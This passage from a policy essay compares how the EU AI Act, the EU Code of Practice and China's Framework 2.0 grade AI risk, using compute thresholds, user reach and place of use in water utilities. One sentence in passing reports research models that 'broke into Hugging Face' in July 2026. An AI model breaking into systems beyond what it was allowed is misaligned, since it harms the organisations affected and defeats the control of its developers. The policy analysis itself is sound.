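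Most of the duties fall on the provider, the company that develops the system or sells it under its own name. Before the sale, the provider must identify and reduce the risks, check the quality of the training data, write technical documentation, and test the system's accuracy and its resistance to attack. The system must keep logs and allow a person to oversee it. A waterworks that uses the system is a deployer and must follow the provider's instructions, assign trained staff to oversee the system, and keep the logs. If the system becomes dangerous, the waterworks must stop using it and tell the provider.

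These duties were due to start on 2 August 2026. In July, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 because the technical standards and the national authorities that would enforce the rules were late. AI that serves as a safety component in products such as medical devices has until 2 August 2028.

A system already on the market when the duties begin stays exempt until its design changes significantly. The exemption covers the whole type and model, so a supplier that sells one pressure alarm in November 2027 can keep selling identical ones for years. Systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design hasn't changed.

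### Which jobs count

The July amendment also redefined "safety component" to mean a component whose purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to people or property, or whose failure would endanger them. Systems used only for convenience, efficiency or optimisation don't qualify unless their failure would endanger health and safety. The European Commission has drafted guidelines for applying the critical infrastructure entry. The law firm McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* describes them as a "narrow gateway" because a system must meet several conditions at once.

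The Commission's help page, AI Act Service Desk's *Critical Infrastructure*, gives examples:

| AI system | High-risk? | Explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Pressure sensor in a drinking water network | Yes | It is a safety component in the water supply |
| Prediction of sewage overflows that affect drinking water | Yes | The same |
| Detection of anomalies to support decisions about grid stability or shutdowns | Yes | It supports critical functions |
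| Warnings to a grid control centre about likely outages | No | It is one precaution among several, and the operator decides what to do |
| Prediction of when a gas pipeline needs maintenance | No | The existing safety systems work independently of it |
| Forecasts of imbalances in the grid | No | It has no direct link to harm, although a fault could affect grid stability |

The two grid-monitoring examples are hard to tell apart because both systems look for signs of trouble and leave the decision to a person, yet only one is classed as high-risk. A supplier that wants to avoid the high-risk duties has an incentive to describe its product as an extra precaution.

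The water agent's jobs fall on both sides of this line. Reading sensors is high-risk if the utility relies on the agent to raise the alarm when pressure drops, but probably not if the agent uses the readings only to predict repairs. Drafting work orders also seems exempt, although a bad order could lead a crew to shut off a hospital's water. Changing pump settings to save electricity is exempt as optimisation unless a wrong setting would endanger people's health.

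Apollo's checklist would treat the job with write access to the pumps as the most dangerous. Under the Act, an agent that can only read may carry heavier duties than one that changes settings, because the duties depend on whether the agent protects people or could endanger them by failing. That is reasonable for a pressure alarm, since a missed alarm can do as much damage as a wrong command.

### General-purpose models: computing, tools and reach

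A general-purpose model can do many kinds of tasks, and other companies can build it into their own products. The Act requires the model's developer to document it and give those companies the information they need. If the model poses what the Act calls systemic risk, the developer must also test it (including with simulated attacks), assess and reduce the large-scale dangers, report serious incidents, and protect the model from theft.

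Article 51 of the Act contains the main trigger for these extra duties. A model is presumed to pose systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, a hundredth of the training limit that Aguirre proposed. The July amendments did not change this article, as shown in the marked-up copy of the Act in the law firm Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026).

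Developers can estimate the figure before they start. For a typical language model, it is roughly

operations = 6 × parameters × training tokens.

Training a model with 100 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes about 9 × 10²⁴ operations, just below the threshold. Training it on 20 trillion tokens takes 1.2 × 10²⁵, which is above the threshold. The developer must then notify the Commission, though it can argue that its model is an exception.

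The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold if its capabilities or impact are equivalent. Annex XIII of the Act lists what the Commission should consider:

- the model's size, its training data and the computing used to train it
- the kinds of input and output it handles
- its test results, taking into account its autonomy and the tools it has access to
- its reach in the European market
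- the number of registered end users.

The Act presumes that a model has a high impact because of its reach once its developer has made it available to at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU. Reach is only one of the listed criteria, and the Commission must then decide whether the extra duties apply. The Act still writes into law part of the argument from the CrowdStrike outage, that wide deployment matters in its own right.

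The count is crude. It treats 10,000 bakeries that use a model to write newsletters the same as 10,000 waterworks that use it to monitor their pipes. It might also count a supplier that builds the model into a product and sells it to 500 utilities as one business user, and it may miss people who download an open-weight model.

The EU's *Code of Practice* (2025) gives developers a way to show that they meet their duties. Its safety chapter divides the sources of systemic risk into what a model can do, how it tends to behave, and what it can reach or how people use it. The last group includes access to tools, other AI systems, computing power, and physical systems such as critical infrastructure, as well as the number of users and the degree of human oversight. Developers that sign the Code must therefore consider a model's connections when they assess risks such as AI-aided hacking.

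The Code does not specify which connections a model may have at each capability level. It is also less useful when developers don't know what their customers have connected a model to.

### China's five grades

China's AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0 came out on 15 September 2025. The main body behind it is TC260, a committee that writes many of the country's technical standards for AI, and it worked under the guidance of the internet regulator. SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*, a summary from a European project that follows Chinese standards, lists three factors that determine a system's risk:

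- the application scenario, meaning where people use the system and for what
- the system's level of intelligence
- the scale on which people use it.

The framework has five grades of risk: low, moderate, considerable, major and extremely serious. Sheehan and Singer (2025), in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, give the same three factors but call the grading "relatively high-level". The framework leaves each sector's regulators to adapt the grading. A water regulator, for instance, would have to decide how many towns an AI system must serve before its risk goes from considerable to major.

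The first version of the framework, from September 2024, already included capability and place of use. According to LexisNexis' *Update to China's AI framework*, it proposed that developers register a system if either its computing and reasoning abilities reached a threshold or people used it in specific industries. Version 2.0 also grades risk by scale of use.

The new version also warns that a defect in an open-source model can spread to the many systems built from it, a common-cause failure like the CrowdStrike outage. It proposes only to assess such flaws more thoroughly, which Sheehan and Singer find unsatisfying. To guard against a loss of control, the framework suggests circuit breakers and "one-click control" for extreme situations, with people keeping the final decision at critical stages.

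### What is law and what is advice

| Document | Legal force | Who has to act |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, critical infrastructure | Binding from 2 December 2027 | Providers and deployers |
| AI Act, general-purpose models | Binding since August 2025, with fines possible since August 2026 | Developers |
| EU Code of Practice | Voluntary | Developers that sign it |
| China's Framework 2.0 | Advice | Nobody, until regulators adopt it |

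Signing the Code does not create a legal presumption that a developer complies with the Act. The European Union describes the legal effect of such codes as limited, although developers can rely on a code the Commission has assessed as adequate. The Act's duties apply whether or not a developer signs, which distinguishes them from the thresholds companies set for themselves.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) lists Framework 2.0 as voluntary guidance, but it may not stay voluntary for long. Ten days after publishing it, TC260 invited organisations to help draft a formal standard for grading risk. Sheehan and Singer expect China to turn its framework into binding rules much faster than the United States is likely to with its own voluntary framework. They point out that standards on labelling AI-generated content were in effect about a year after the Chinese framework's first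 version.

China already has binding AI rules, but Sheehan and Singer find that the rules' main purpose has been to control politically sensitive content. A separate national standard for the safety of generative AI services took effect on 1 November 2025. CSET's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), an English translation with commentary, casts doubt on whether the standard's stricter measures can be enforced while Chinese companies compete so fiercely. Authorities can also act without a grading system, as they did with the notices against OpenClaw in state offices.

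### A weak model everywhere and a strong model in one laboratory

Suppose every water company in a country uses the same small AI program, which can only raise pressure alarms, while a single laboratory uses one of the world's most capable models to plan chemistry experiments.

| | Pressure alarm in every waterworks | Leading model in one laboratory |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, critical infrastructure | High-risk | Not covered |
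| AI Act, general-purpose models | Not covered, because it has only one job | Extra duties for the developer if it puts the model on the market |
| China, application scenario | Serious | Depends on the experiments |
| China, level of intelligence | Low | High |
| China, scale of use | Large | Small |

The Act covers the pressure alarm, but the provider's duties are the same whether it has one customer or 5,000. The Act takes reach into account only in its rules for general-purpose models, not in those for critical infrastructure. The program's most dangerous feature is that one fault could silence the alarms in every town, but this adds nothing to the provider's duties. The provider must monitor the system after the sale and report serious incidents, but a fault in a rarely used alarm may go unnoticed until the alarm is needed.

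If the alarm ran on a small general-purpose language model, the Commission could consider how many users the model has. But it would have trouble imposing the extra duties based on reach alone, because the Act defines systemic risk in terms of the abilities of the most advanced models. A developer could argue that a weak model cannot pose such a risk, no matter how many waterworks depend on it.

The Act would also largely exempt the laboratory's model if the laboratory built it solely for scientific research and never supplied it to anyone. The models that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 were research models too, and OpenAI did not intend to release most of them. Rules that apply only once a company puts a model on the market are a weak protection against accidents during research.

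China's three factors describe both systems better, but the result depends on how a regulator combines them. With invented scores from 1 to 5, the alarm might get 5 for scenario, 1 for intelligence and 5 for scale, while the laboratory's model might get 3, 5 and 1. Taking the highest score, as Toh and Jain do in their tiers, puts both systems in the top grade. Averaging gives the alarm 3.7 and the model 3, so neither reaches the top grade. Averaging is worse for safety because it hides extremes, as an average capability score does.

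### Numbers that age

The threshold of 10²⁵ operations will become a less accurate measure of ability as training methods improve. If the computing needed to reach a given ability halved each year, a model that took 8 × 10²⁵ operations to train in 2026 would take only 10²⁵ in 2029, and an equally capable model would fall below the threshold a year later. Cheaper computing causes the opposite problem, because more companies can afford to exceed 10²⁵, including some whose models are far behind the best.

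The Commission can change the threshold by a delegated act, a simplified procedure that gives the European Parliament and the member states' governments three months to object. In the meantime, it can also designate individual models. The list of high-risk uses can also be changed, according to the legal commentary *Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. and Council of June 13, 2024*.

The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), by an international group with Chinese and British leaders, defines frontier AI by what it can do and sets no computing threshold. It adds that whether a system counts as frontier can change with its tools, permissions and environment. That definition will stay useful as the technology changes, but a company can't use it to work out before training whether the law will apply. The Act's combination of a computing threshold and a power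 to make exceptions seems more practical, provided the Commission uses that power.

Grading by place of use goes out of date much more slowly than either. For example, a town will still need safe water pressure in 2040, whatever kind of AI monitors it.

### Users who are hard to count in advance

Before releasing a model, a developer knows how much computing it used for training, but not how many businesses will sign up. By the time the model has 10,000 business users, many of them may depend on it, so a new restriction could disrupt their work.

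This is a good reason not to rely on reach alone, but a weaker reason not to count users at all, because a company that hosts its model can see the number rising. A law could impose duties at lower user counts, such as a test for shared faults at 1,000 business users. A regulator could also set an adjustable cap of the kind Koh and Sanguanmoo recommend, and would then know the maximum reach in advance. Neither method works well for open-weight models.

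The Act provides for trials before a system goes on sale. The July amendment requires each EU country to have at least one "regulatory sandbox" running by 2 August 2027. Companies can test AI systems there under supervision for a limited time, sometimes in real conditions. Like any small trial, a sandbox would reveal little about faults that appear only with wide use. Acemoglu and Lensman use the same term for a temporary ban in the most dangerous sectors.

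### Small utilities and a late start

Duties based on where a system is used apply to many small organisations. A town waterworks with three operators has to assign someone to oversee a high-risk system and keep its logs, much as a national water company does. The Act lightens the burden mainly for small providers, which can submit simplified documentation and run a quality system suited to their size.

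A waterworks can also become a provider by accident. If its engineers set up a general-purpose assistant to watch the pressure alarms, they have given it a high-risk purpose, and the waterworks takes on the provider's duties. The July amendment requires the original supplier to help by sharing documentation, known weaknesses and technical access, unless it has clearly specified that customers must not turn its product into a high-risk system. One sentence in the terms of use could therefore leave three operators with work meant for a software company. A small utility would be much better off buying a finished alarm from a provider that accepts the duties.

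There was a case for the postponement, since it gives everyone more time to prepare and companies can't easily follow standards that don't exist yet. But AI use will continue in the meantime, and if the number of AI systems in European infrastructure doubled every year, it would grow to about two and a half times its size during the 16-month delay. The exemption for existing systems leaves those systems outside the rules for even longer. It also gives suppliers a reason to launch products before December 2027 and then avoid improving the design, even if a safer version is possible.

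Few other countries offer a model to copy. The World Internet Conference assessed 24 countries using public information up to August 2026 and found that fewer than 30 per cent (at most seven) had relatively stable arrangements for limiting AI systems' permissions and controlling their deployment. A European waterworks that buys an AI alarm in 2027 can close part of the gap with a contract that requires the supplier to meet the Act's standards from delivery.
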